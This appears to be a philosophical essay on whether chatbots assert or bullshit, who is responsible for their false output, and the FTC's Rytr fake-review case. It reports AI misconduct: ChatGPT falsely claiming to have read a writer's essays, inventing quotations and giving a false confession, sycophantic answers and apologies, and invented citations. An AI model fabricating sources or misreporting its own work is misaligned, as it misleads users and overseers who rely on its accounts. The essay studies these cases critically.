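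The chatbot on an airline's website falls somewhere in between. Several philosophers have suggested that such a chatbot speaks as a proxy. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she makes is his. They also give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. Likewise, when an airline offers a chatbot to answer questions about refunds, the chatbot plausibly speaks for the airline on that subject, even when an answer contradicts the airline's own policy. There must be limits to this, since a rude poem about the airline that a passenger gets the chatbot to write does not express the airline's opinion of itself.

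Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also discuss proxies in *AI assertion*, and Williams and Bayne take an objection from them. A proxy who reads out a script asserts nothing herself, but a spokesperson who is free to choose her words asserts something about what her principal thinks. The refund chatbot composes each answer afresh, so it resembles the spokesperson, but then it would need whatever abilities a spokesperson needs to assert things. Calling it a proxy therefore doesn't settle whether an AI can be a speaker. This may not matter much for the airline, though, because a shop can be committed to a price that a machine printed on a label without anyone supposing that the machine spoke.

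### When someone repeats bullshit

Frankfurt held in 2002 that bullshit is still bullshit when someone repeats it, insofar as the person who originated it did not care whether it was true. This seems to help with texts that pass through several hands. Suppose a man invents a statistic to win an argument in a pub, and his friend believes it and repeats it at work. The statistic is still bullshit, but the friend is only gullible. In the same way, the student could be passing on bullshit in her list of references without being a bullshitter, if she believed that the books existed.

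Hicks and his co-authors quote the remark and point out that it leaves open who the originator is. If it is the student, the remark adds nothing, because her own indifference would already make her a bullshitter. They think a student who cared about accuracy would not use a program notorious for making up sources. That criticism was fairer of the tools available in 2024 than it is of tools that look sources up. They also recognize that her indifference has limits, since she would not hand in a recipe for Bakewell tarts if she had asked for an essay on the philosophy of science. She controls the topic but is not the source of the particular claims.

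If they come from ChatGPT, then Frankfurt's unconcerned "someone" has to include a program, which is the point in dispute. One could instead look to the people whose writing went into the training data. Many of them cared a great deal about the truth, and one might reverse Frankfurt's remark and say that a careful statement remains careful when a machine repeats it. This is somewhat plausible for a sentence that a model reproduces almost word for word from an encyclopedia. But no earlier person wrote the five invented references. They originated with the program, so we need to know whether a program can be the kind of originator that Frankfurt had in mind.

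### Meaning without a speaker

A program cannot state that a book exists unless its output means something, and some philosophers deny that it does. Paul Grice explained meaning through speakers' intentions, and much later work follows him. On such a theory, it is natural to conclude, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) do in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, that a program without intentions produces only shapes that look like sentences. The five references would then not strictly be false, which would make it harder for a teacher to justify marking them wrong.

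Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbot output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

They reject the claim that meaning requires intentions, for people as well as for AI. In one example, a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her sentence is false and she loses the point, although she intended neither the word nor its meaning. In another, a doctor texts "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse instead of to the doctor's child. The message still has a meaning for the nurse, who acts on it by carrying out a test at four.

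A wave that happens to leave "Spain" in the sand has not written a word, so if intentions don't make a string of letters a word, something else must. Stone and Stojnić think the string's history does. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise is a separate English coinage. Which one a speaker utters depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary she drew on and whom she got it from. Stone and Stojnić argue that a language model acquires words in a comparable way. Training on human text separates the two rackets by the words that appear around them, such as "serve" and "tennis" for one and "din" and "banging" for the other, and the resulting representations influence what the model generates. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program does not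 intend to follow the rules.

The general theory behind this is controversial, particularly the claim that linguistic rules, never the speaker's intentions, determine whom "she" refers to. But the examples of slips of the tongue are convincing even without the theory, and the conclusion is modest. Stone and Stojnić say that a sentence can be meaningful without the chatbot having asserted or meant anything.

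Their main example shows why this is useful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT generated lavish praise. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it produced the answer that it was reading "every word", along with quotations that were not in them. It had not retrieved the essays. Because the answer had its ordinary meaning, anyone can see that it was false without taking a view on what ChatGPT wanted, and that is enough for an output test of bullshit.

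### Intentions, commitments and something to lose

Asserting something takes more than producing a meaningful sentence. In an example from Williams and Bayne, someone says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone and asserts nothing. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), sort theories of assertion by whether they define it through its norms, effects, causes or the commitments that go with it. A chatbot most easily counts as asserting something under a theory based only on effects, since chatbots change what people believe.

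On Grice's theory, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of recognising it. Stone and Stojnić doubt that training gives a chatbot such intentions, because it rewards texts, and a text can score well whatever it conveys. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right, and adds that he thinks it is P. A model that has learned to flatter might generate "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. Its training has given it a preference for the word "yes", and it isn't trying to convey any particular proposition.

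They also point out that an intention, as many philosophers understand it, commits an agent to a course of action and rules out alternatives, whereas a chatbot produces whatever scores best. This seems less convincing for current tools that draw up a plan and follow it for hours, because sticking to a plan is a large part of having an intention in this sense. However, a plan to repair software is not an intention about what a reader should believe, so Grice's conditions may remain unmet.

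Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view on which asserting something means committing to its truth. On this view, people who assert something should be ready to defend it when someone objects, and to withdraw it if they can't. Chatbots often produce defences and withdrawals, but it is less clear that they are bound by any commitment. A chatbot may withdraw a claim for one user and then repeat it to the next, and nobody would accuse it of breaking a commitment.

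Butlin and Viebahn concede more to machines than most critics do. They set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. One trained further to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet it but still fails the second. Williams and Bayne take the second requirement to mean that people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their assessments, but it fails the last condition because nothing is bad for it.

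Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with an imaginary thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself when enough people press its complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody has punished it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have anything to lose, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

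Someone who only wants correct information may wonder why this matters. Airport passengers who hear the right gate announced will find their plane whether the speaker was an employee or a computer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) grants that a machine's "quasi-assertions" might pass on knowledge just as well as assertions do. It still argues that present models don't assert anything, because cooperative speakers owe each other respect and the models are not partners in that relationship.

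Having something to lose matters more for bullshit than it does in the airport case. Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to get away with what he says, which makes sense only if he could lose something by being caught. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that ChatGPT has nothing to lose, it lacks the one interest in truth that a bullshitter has, and it seems less like a human bullshitter than the comparison with a bluffing student suggests.

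### Chatbots as fictional characters

Users nevertheless ask chatbots questions and learn from the answers. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts the traditional theories on which chatbot output is literally meaningless, and argues that it is useful because users engage in make-believe. They treat the text as if a character had written it, and within this fiction the character makes assertions.

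Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He considered this delusional, but Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the machine was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

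Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. A teacher may say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and her pupils will find it on the map without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory calls this prop-oriented make-believe, because people are interested in the real object and use the fiction only to learn about it. Similarly, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, because Siri does not say anything, but people can use it to find out when the film starts.

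If this is right, the speaker exists only inside the game. The character called ChatGPT may be a bullshitter, as Iago is a liar, but there is no point in holding a fictional character responsible, so anyone who wants to complain about the text has to turn to real people.

The theory fits a private chat best. It cannot cover readers who do not know that a program wrote the text, and Mallory agrees that somebody who unknowingly argues with a bot on Twitter isn't playing a game. Much the same is true of the teacher with the essay. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator. He accepts this and says that newer chatbots are better props, just as characters in recent computer games are more lifelike than Pac-Man but equally fictional. But he intended the theory only for the chatbots that existed in 2023. It gets harder to defend as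 the tools do more, because an agent that books a flight has really booked it, whatever the user was imagining.

### Something less than a full speaker

Williams and Bayne reject the choice between treating a chatbot as a speaker and treating it as a prop. They start from a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not grasp the norms of assertion or think about what her listener believes, and she doesn't care about her reputation. It would be odd to deny that she is telling people something, or to say that she asserts things just as her older brother does. Williams and Bayne call what she does "proto-assertion" and apply the idea to chatbots.

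They have several reasons for thinking that chatbots get this far. People use chatbots because their output is often informative, and being informative is arguably part of their function. Chatbots also generate stories, warnings and questions. Something goes wrong when a chatbot makes up a fact but not when it makes up a story, and it is hard to describe what without supposing that the chatbot presents some of its output as fact. Finally, chatbots, unlike thermometers, can explain a claim, defend it and take it back.

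Many of the standard objections then apply only to *full* assertion. A model that has never seen anything lacks a complete grasp of "red", but so does a blind person, who can still understand a good deal about it. Belief may also come in degrees, and researchers have found states inside some models that track whether a statement is true and influence the output. Other philosophers think speech acts do not come in degrees. They say a person has either asserted something or not, just as a person has either promised or not.

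Cappelen and Dever go much further than Williams and Bayne. They defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans" that knows, believes and wants things (2025, quoted in Stone and Stojnić). They take users' ordinary descriptions of chatbots at face value. Stone and Stojnić object that the thesis doesn't explain what a chatbot's intentions would consist in, given what is known about how chatbots work.

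Proto-assertion is probably the best of the three descriptions, at least for tools that a developer has trained for correctness. But it does little to relieve the people around the tool of responsibility. Adults correct a toddler who gets her facts wrong, but if she passes on a message that causes trouble, they complain to her parents.

### Whether a chatbot can intend to mislead

A speaker produces hard bullshit only if they intend to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks et al. suggest that ChatGPT may have this intention in a "robust, although perhaps not literal" sense, and offer two arguments.

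According to one argument, ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech, and it acquired this function through training, which resembles artificial selection. Training keeps changes that make the output more humanlike and discards others. Philosophers of mind have often used selection to explain how an animal's state can be directed at something, as an intention is. If ChatGPT's function amounts to an intention, it is the intention to pass as an ordinary conversation partner with aims of its own, which would mislead people about what it is doing.

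Selection can produce misleading appearances without any intention to mislead. A hoverfly has stripes because they make birds take it for a wasp, but the hoverfly intends nothing. The argument therefore shows that a chatbot's human manner is no accident and can deceive people, but not that the chatbot intends to deceive them. It also depends on which function one picks, since by the same reasoning a model trained for correctness would have something like an intention to get things right. And most people who open ChatGPT know it is a program, so an attempt to pass as a person would fail from the start.

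The other argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Chess players take this stance when they expect a computer to move its rook because it "wants" to protect its queen. Hicks and his co-authors compare the predictions that follow from different ways of describing ChatGPT. People who think it wants to convey the truth will trust it too much. People who think it is hallucinating will try to correct its inputs, an approach that had worked poorly by the time the paper was written. People who treat it as a hard bullshitter will expect it to make up whatever sounds right, and will know when to be on guard.

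This is a reasonable way to decide how to deal with a chatbot, but the result can change with the tool. If a model searches for sources and its developer has rewarded it for right answers, assuming that it is trying to answer correctly may give better predictions on many questions. The argument also supports soft bullshit better than hard bullshit. Supposing that ChatGPT produces whatever sounds right is enough to predict invented references, and adding that it wants to hide this from the user hardly improves the prediction.

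Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is little more than being predictable in this way, so someone who accepts his whole theory could grant that ChatGPT has intentions. These would be the kind of intentions a chess computer has, and few people feel wronged when a chess computer sets a trap for them.

As a fallback, Hicks and his co-authors argue that, whatever is true of the program, someone involved is trying to deceive the reader about what the text is. If a student wants her teacher to believe that she wrote an essay ChatGPT produced, she is the one trying to deceive, and ChatGPT's intentions are irrelevant.

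### Apologies and moral agency

When Guinzburg pointed out that ChatGPT had made up the quotations, it generated something like a confession that included the words "I owe you a full, honest response". The explanation that followed was also false. It implied that ChatGPT had at least read some of the essays.

Chatbots produce a lot of text of this kind. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot with a complaint that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this must be and wanted to help make things right, although the user had not yet said what the question was.

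Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including that the person apologising accepts blame for something she is in fact responsible for, names the principle she violated, feels regret, and commits herself to making amends and not doing it again. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology to customers on hold. Magnus and colleagues think that a chatbot's apology, despite its detail, belongs with the recording.

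Part of Magnus and colleagues' argument is about language. Apologising is an act performed by speaking, like a judge's giving a verdict, and it requires both the right standing and beliefs about oneself. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that she herself is. A chatbot generates "I" because people wrote it in the training data, and they doubt that the word expresses any belief the chatbot has about itself. So even a chatbot that could assert things might be unable to apologise.

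Make-believe doesn't help much with apologies either. Users who pretend that a chatbot has asserted when a film starts learn something about the film, but pretending that it has apologised only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow that a future chatbot's apologies would at least carry information if it apologised more for serious mistakes than for small ones, and refused to apologise when it had made none. In their view, current chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

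The rest of the argument is moral. An apology repairs a relationship because one party renounces what she did and the other can believe that she will act differently. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots cannot do this because they cannot make plans or keep up long-term relationships. As support, they point out that many chatbots forget a conversation once the user closes it. This is weak support, since the limitation belongs to particular products and is disappearing. Their better point is that even if a chatbot performed better after apologizing, that would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve.

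Strictly speaking, they add, such apologies aren't bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since an apology is neither true nor false. Calling them bullshit would require widening the definition to cover indifference to whether a wrong took place.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that language models are autonomous agents of any kind, let alone moral ones. They hold that an autonomous agent must keep itself in existence by its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They argue that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

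The strongest reply begins with the fact that companies apologise too. People demand apologies from companies and hold them responsible, even though a company has no feelings and does not have beliefs about itself in the way a person does. In a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence, Christian List argued that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. His earlier work with Philip Pettit set out three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility: an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options in the light of evidence, and control which of them it takes. Consciousness and a body are not among these conditions. An AI agent that works on its own for days, weighs moral reasons and changes course because of them might come to meet all three gradually, as children do.

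This reply is hard to dismiss as a claim about what could happen, but it is weaker as a description of present tools, because the comparison with companies fails on the point Butlin and Viebahn emphasise. A company owns assets that a court can take, and it consists of people who can lose their jobs or feel ashamed. It also earns the money it runs on and sets many of its own goals, so it arguably meets the conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros find missing in a language model. One could give an AI agent a fund to pay for the damage it does, but somebody else would have to supply the money, and it is not obvious that the agent would mind losing it.

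Even if an AI agent were responsible, that would not clear everyone else of blame. An employee who knowingly writes a false advertisement may be to blame even when the company is liable for it. Likewise, the student would still have to explain why she handed in a list of books she had never looked for.

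## Whether an AI tool is like a pencil

People can write lies and truths equally well with a pencil, and if somebody forges a letter of recommendation with one, we blame the forger, not the pencil or its manufacturer. If an AI tool is only a better pencil, the student with the invented references is the only bullshitter in her case, and OpenAI is no more responsible for them than a pencil company is for a forged letter.

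Someone who compares an AI tool to a pencil can grant that a pencil doesn't compose anything and still argue that a text misleads nobody until a person decides to use it. The student's list reached her teacher only because she handed it in. Writing tools have also been taking over parts of the work for decades. Word processors fix spelling, suggest synonyms and finish sentences, and it is hard to say when such a program stops being something people write with. Many people also use AI tools to bullshit on purpose, and they would benefit if some of the blame were assigned to the tool.

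### From a rock to a chatbot

Hicks and his co-authors think the comparison with a pen leaves something out. They mention several simpler objects, and it helps to put these in order.

A rock produces no sentences. A book contains sentences, which may all be bullshit, but an author wrote them and they are the same for every reader. A pen can be used to write new sentences, but they all come from the person holding it. A dictionary or thesaurus supplies some of the words. Hicks and his co-authors describe marking papers in which a student had obviously used one to sound sophisticated. They think the result can be bullshit, but that it would be wrong to call the dictionary a bullshit artist. The student picked every word, even if she picked badly. ChatGPT supplies whole sentences, including claims the user never had in mind.

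With the book, the pen and the dictionary, either the author or the user chose each claim. Possibly nobody chose the claims in ChatGPT's output, and this seems to be the main difference between it and the other tools. It can't be the only one, though, because nobody chooses a Magic 8 Ball's answers for the occasion either. Few people would worry about who is responsible when someone shakes the toy and it shows an answer such as "Outlook good", because the manufacturer wrote all twenty answers and hardly anyone takes them for information.

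Hicks and his co-authors add that ChatGPT, unlike pens and dictionaries, is designed in a way that makes attempts at bullshit more likely to succeed. A student who has read nothing and owns only a pencil will probably write an essay that shows it. ChatGPT would give her essay a confident tone, an orderly argument and a list of sources, which teachers usually rely on to judge whether a student has done the reading. A thesaurus can do a little of this too, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

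### Four differences that matter

The series suggests four questions to ask about any writing tool.

1. **Who supplies the claims?** If the user supplies all of them, any falsehood in the text started with her, whether she was lying, bullshitting or mistaken.
2. **Can the maker foresee and shape what comes out?** A pencil company can't make a pencil that is worse at writing false sentences. A developer can make a chatbot that invents fewer references.
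3. **Does the user know what the tool will write?** Someone writing with a pencil knows the sentence before it is on the paper. Someone using a chatbot sees the sentence only afterwards, and seeing it does not tell her whether it is true.
4. **Does the tool make bullshit more convincing?** If it does, readers lose some of the signs that would have warned them.

The table applies these questions to a pencil, a chatbot and two tools that fall between them.

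| | Pencil | Spellchecker | Calculator with a hidden fault | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the claims? | The user | The user, apart from a changed word here and there | The user chooses the sum, the tool supplies the answer | Often mostly the tool |
| Can the maker foresee and shape the output? | No | Yes, through the word list and rules | Yes, by testing and repair | In general, but not sentence by sentence |
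| Does the user know what it will write? | Yes | Usually, if she approves each change | No | No |
| Does it make bullshit more convincing? | Hardly | A little | A little, because exact figures look reliable | Yes, a great deal |

The calculator is the most useful comparison. Suppose a nurse works out a dose on a calculator that gives wrong answers whenever she divides by seven, and the patient gets an overdose. The calculator is clearly a tool, and it has no more of a mind than a pencil does. Yet it would be absurd for the manufacturer to say that only the nurse was responsible, because she relied on the device for something she did not already know, and the manufacturer was in a position to make it reliable. Calling something a tool therefore does not settle whether its maker shares the responsibility.

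A chatbot also differs from a faulty calculator, whose wrong answers come from a defect that an engineer can find and repair. Hicks and his co-authors point out that a chatbot produces invented references by the same process as real ones, so there is no separate fault to repair. Users also have less reason to expect perfection from a chatbot than from a calculator, but this counts in the developer's favour only if they know how often the chatbot goes wrong on the kind of question they are asking.

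### Whether tools are neutral

The pencil argument applies the more general view that technology is morally neutral and only its uses are good or bad. People often express this view with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Philosophers have attacked it more often than they have defended it, and Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the one clear exception. Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) challenges those who say that artefacts contain values to show that their claim is more than a figure of speech.

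The best-known example is a set of overpasses in New York, supposedly built too low for buses to pass under, which kept poor and mostly black residents away from the beach. Someone who measures an overpass will find its height, but won't find racism in it. The story is disputed, and one article that Pitt cites counts it among the field's "urban legends". But if it were true, we could describe it simply without mentioning values in objects. Somebody chose the height for a racist reason, and the overpass went on keeping those residents away.

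This suggests that Pitt could be right about objects without helping the makers of AI tools much. IEET, a think tank that writes about emerging technologies, published a post observing that the neutrality view seems to absolve inventors and engineers of responsibility for the ill effects of their creations. But the view clears a pencil of blame only because it is an object. Designing and selling pencils are things people do, so if the pencil company is also blameless, it must be for another reason. According to Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), traditional ethics assesses only agents and their acts, so calling a gun morally neutral is as much a mistake as calling it bad. A traditional moralist can therefore agree that ChatGPT is neither good nor bad and still ask whether OpenAI acted well in releasing it.

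Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities, and so not neutral, but are not moral agents. They are not agents because they cannot freely form an intention to act, as a person can. But they differ from natural objects such as sticks because somebody designed them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She calls this the artefact's "intentionality", which here means roughly that it is directed at producing some result, not that it wants anything.

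Johnson's example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child many years later. Nobody meant to kill that child, and no soldier or designer is nearby when the mine explodes. Johnson thinks it would still be wrong to treat the explosion like a rockfall. The designer built a device that explodes under anything heavy enough, the soldiers chose the field, and the mine did what it was made to do. She concludes that an evaluation should consider the designer, the artefact and the user together.

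A landmine is a poor match for a chatbot because it always does the same thing. But Johnson also discusses a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways of breaking into them. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. She doesn't accept their ignorance as a reason to treat the program as acting alone. She says both engaged in risky behaviour by starting something whose consequences they cannot foresee.

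This fits the case of the invented references well. Neither OpenAI nor the student knew what her list would contain, but both knew or could have known that they did not know. But taking a risk is not always wrong, and a chatbot produces a great deal of useful text, whereas the program in Johnson's example is harmful by design. Johnson's account explains why the developer's responsibility should be considered, but it gives no rule for deciding how much blame anyone should bear.

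Verbeek goes further than Johnson, arguing in *Morality in Design* (2008) that technologies shape what their users do and how they see their situation. A speed bump makes drivers slow down. Ultrasound scans show the fetus as a separate being and a possible patient, so parents face decisions they would not otherwise have had to make. Designers do not plan all of these effects. For example, mobile phones led young people to make fewer appointments because they could call one another at any time.

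Writing tools plausibly have effects of this kind. A student with a pencil has to think of something before she can write it down, whereas with a chatbot she starts with a finished essay and has to find a reason to change it. When she is tired and the essay reads well, it is easiest to leave it alone.

Verbeek grants that artefacts have no minds and no freedom, but he says that intentions are spread over people and their tools, which he calls "hybrid intentionality". This is harder to accept, because the speed bump influences the driver as the council intended, and it is not clear what is gained by saying that the bump shares the intention. His observations about influence hold up without this claim. They also apply to pencils, since people write differently when they can rub things out, so on their own they can't show that a chatbot is a different sort of thing. But the pencil argument depends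 on the user's choice, and his observations do show that the tool's design partly shapes that choice.

### The Rytr case

The pencil argument has played a part in a US legal dispute over an AI writing tool. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive business practices, took action against Rytr, a company that sold an AI "writing assistant". Subscribers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters of text or $29 for an unlimited amount. They could choose among 43 kinds of writing, including emails, articles, story plots and a category called "Testimonial & Review".

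A user picked a tone and typed a few keywords to get a review. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the tool then added specific details unrelated to what the user had entered. When someone typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", it generated a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat than ever. Someone else typed that they had called a roofing company for an inspection, and got a review narrated by a roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

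The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied others with the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and that offering the service was an unfair practice because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The agency also alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. According to the complaint, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day.

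Two consumer groups supported the FTC in public comments. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their own experience of a product. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the tool's design made misleading and fraudulent reviews by far its most likely use. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* reported that Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. On 16 December 2024, the FTC approved a final order banning Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

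Two of the five commissioners voted against this. In the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson objected that the majority's theory would also apply to makers of pencils, paper, printers or word processors, since someone might use any of these to deceive. He added that people could use almost any technology illegally, and that the law should punish those who lie with AI exactly as if they had used "quill and parchment".

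Ferguson accepted that toolmakers can be liable. In a 1922 case, a clothing company falsely labelled garments as wool and sold them to retailers who knew the truth. The Supreme Court held the company responsible because it had given the retailers the means to deceive their customers. Courts have also upheld orders against the makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries and which had no other purpose. But when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, Ferguson argued, the supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to break the law. He mentioned a clockmaker that let another firm use its trademark, knew that the firm was deceiving buyers with it, and did nothing.

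Ferguson's argument is therefore more careful than the slogan about guns, because it depends on what a product can be used for and what its supplier knows. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use. By the same reasoning, a pencil company that knowingly supplied a forger could also be held responsible.

A second dissent, the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), described the tool as a "neutral" drafting aid. Users chose the tone and decided whether to revise a draft and whether to post it. Holyoak also asked why Rytr would have offered up to three versions of each review if it expected people to post them blindly. This is a good question, although three versions would also help someone who wanted to post three fake reviews.

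Another of Holyoak's arguments makes it harder to call the tool neutral. She imagines a customer who reads about shedding in the draft on dog shampoo and only then remembers that her own dog has been shedding *more*. The customer corrects the draft and publishes a better review than she would have written alone. This could happen, but only because the tool supplied a claim she had not thought of, which a pencil could not do. The benefit Holyoak describes and the harm the majority feared come from the same feature, so she can hardly credit the tool with the benefit and blame the harm entirely on the user.

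A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC adopted the dissenters' view and set the order aside. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) noted that the agency had only two members by then, Mark Meador and Ferguson, who had become chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* repeats the list that begins with pencils and gives two main reasons for the decision. One is that the complaint had not shown a violation, because it did not identify any generated review that anybody had published or allege that Rytr knew of any deception. The other is that a ban without a violation burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had directed the FTC to review its old orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described the decision as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

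The first reason is serious, because if thousands of fake reviews had harmed consumers, the FTC would probably have found at least one. The new order is less convincing about the tool's legitimate uses. The FTC claims that the complaint had acknowledged one such use, creating an editable first draft, but the paragraph it cites mentions only "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" that the tool generates quickly and with little effort.

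The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the FTC of putting technology companies' profits above people. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) noted that the agency had also reminded companies in writing of its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and concluded that it would now focus more on those who publish such reviews and less on the tools that can produce them.

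No court ruled on the case, and the FTC reached opposite conclusions from the same complaint after its membership changed, so neither outcome settles whether AI tools are like pencils in law, let alone in morality. The dispute over what Rytr knew is more instructive. A pencil company has no idea what its customers write, so it can almost never meet Ferguson's condition. Rytr ran its tool on its own website and had records of how many reviews each subscriber generated. Nobody can honestly review 1,200 handbags a day, so a company that looked at such records would have some reason to know that the reviews were fake, but the complaint did not establish that anyone at Rytr had looked.

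### When the comparison works

The comparison works best when the user supplies the claims and the tool only words them. In such cases, the user can't excuse a false claim by saying that the AI wrote it. Suppose a landlord knows that a flat's bedroom wall is wet but tells a chatbot to write a friendly advertisement saying the flat has no damp. The chatbot may write a more persuasive advertisement than he could, but the lie is his, just as it would be if he wrote it in pencil. Someone who dictates true facts and asks for better grammar is also using the tool much as she would use a pencil and a friend's help.

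The pencil comparison gets weaker as the tool supplies more of the claims. A customer who has used a dog shampoo and likes it might type "dog shampoo" into a review generator and post the resulting text about reduced shedding because she agrees with the general sentiment. She has then published a false statement about her dog that she would never have written herself. She should have read the text more carefully, but a pencil would not have supplied the false detail. The student's five references are a similar case, since the student could hardly have invented five plausible books on the First World War by accident.

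The comparison with a pencil fails when the user is also the reader. A person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and gets a wrong answer, has received a misleading text rather than written one. If the chatbot were like a pencil, we would have to say that she misled herself. The same goes for a passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds. If anyone is using that chatbot as a writing tool, it is more plausibly the airline.

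If a pencil company coats its pencils in poisonous paint and children chew them, the company is responsible and can't defend itself by saying that pencils are neutral, because it chose the paint. It isn't responsible for false sentences written with its pencils, because it has no influence over what people write. An AI developer has some influence over how often its tool generates false sentences, so that reason excuses the developer only in part.

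## What the user answers for

Hicks and his co-authors name a bullshitter without having to settle whether ChatGPT has a mind. They say it is the person using it, and give two reasons:

1. The user does not care whether the text is true.
2. The user wants the reader to believe it.

This treats a chatbot's user much like somebody who bullshits with a pencil.

The second reason needs adjusting, because the student's teacher already knows what caused the First World War, and the student probably doesn't mind whether the essay changes the teacher's opinion. The student wants a grade, so she needs the teacher to believe she has done the reading. That makes the essay hard bullshit if she also doesn't care whether it is true.

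### Three users

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot how fast the market for garden furniture is growing. It gives a figure of 6% a year, and he puts it on a slide for a client because it looks about right. He would have used 4% or 9% just as readily. He doesn't care whether the figure is true but wants the client to believe it, so he is a bullshitter, even if 6% turns out to be correct. This is so whether or not the chatbot asserted anything, just as it would be if he had overheard the figure on a train.

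The argument works less well for people who trust the tool. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of a man sentenced to life in prison for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials to summarise, presuming he would get "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Aarons called it an honest mistake.

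If he was telling the truth, he wanted the court to believe the testimony because he believed it himself. In that case, he was not indifferent to the truth as the consultant was, and the argument does not make him a bullshitter. But it is hard to call this an honest error without qualification, since he left all the work of getting the facts right to ChatGPT. One of the justices asked him whether he watched the news or read anything, because lawyers relying on AI hallucinations were "an above-the-fold story every single day". She was applying the less demanding of the standards for blame that philosophers discuss, which requires only that he could have known.

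This excuse gets weaker as more people hear about invented citations. But it should also get stronger as the tools improve, because it is reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right. Compared with a user in 2023, a user in 2026 may have a better tool and less excuse for not knowing its faults.

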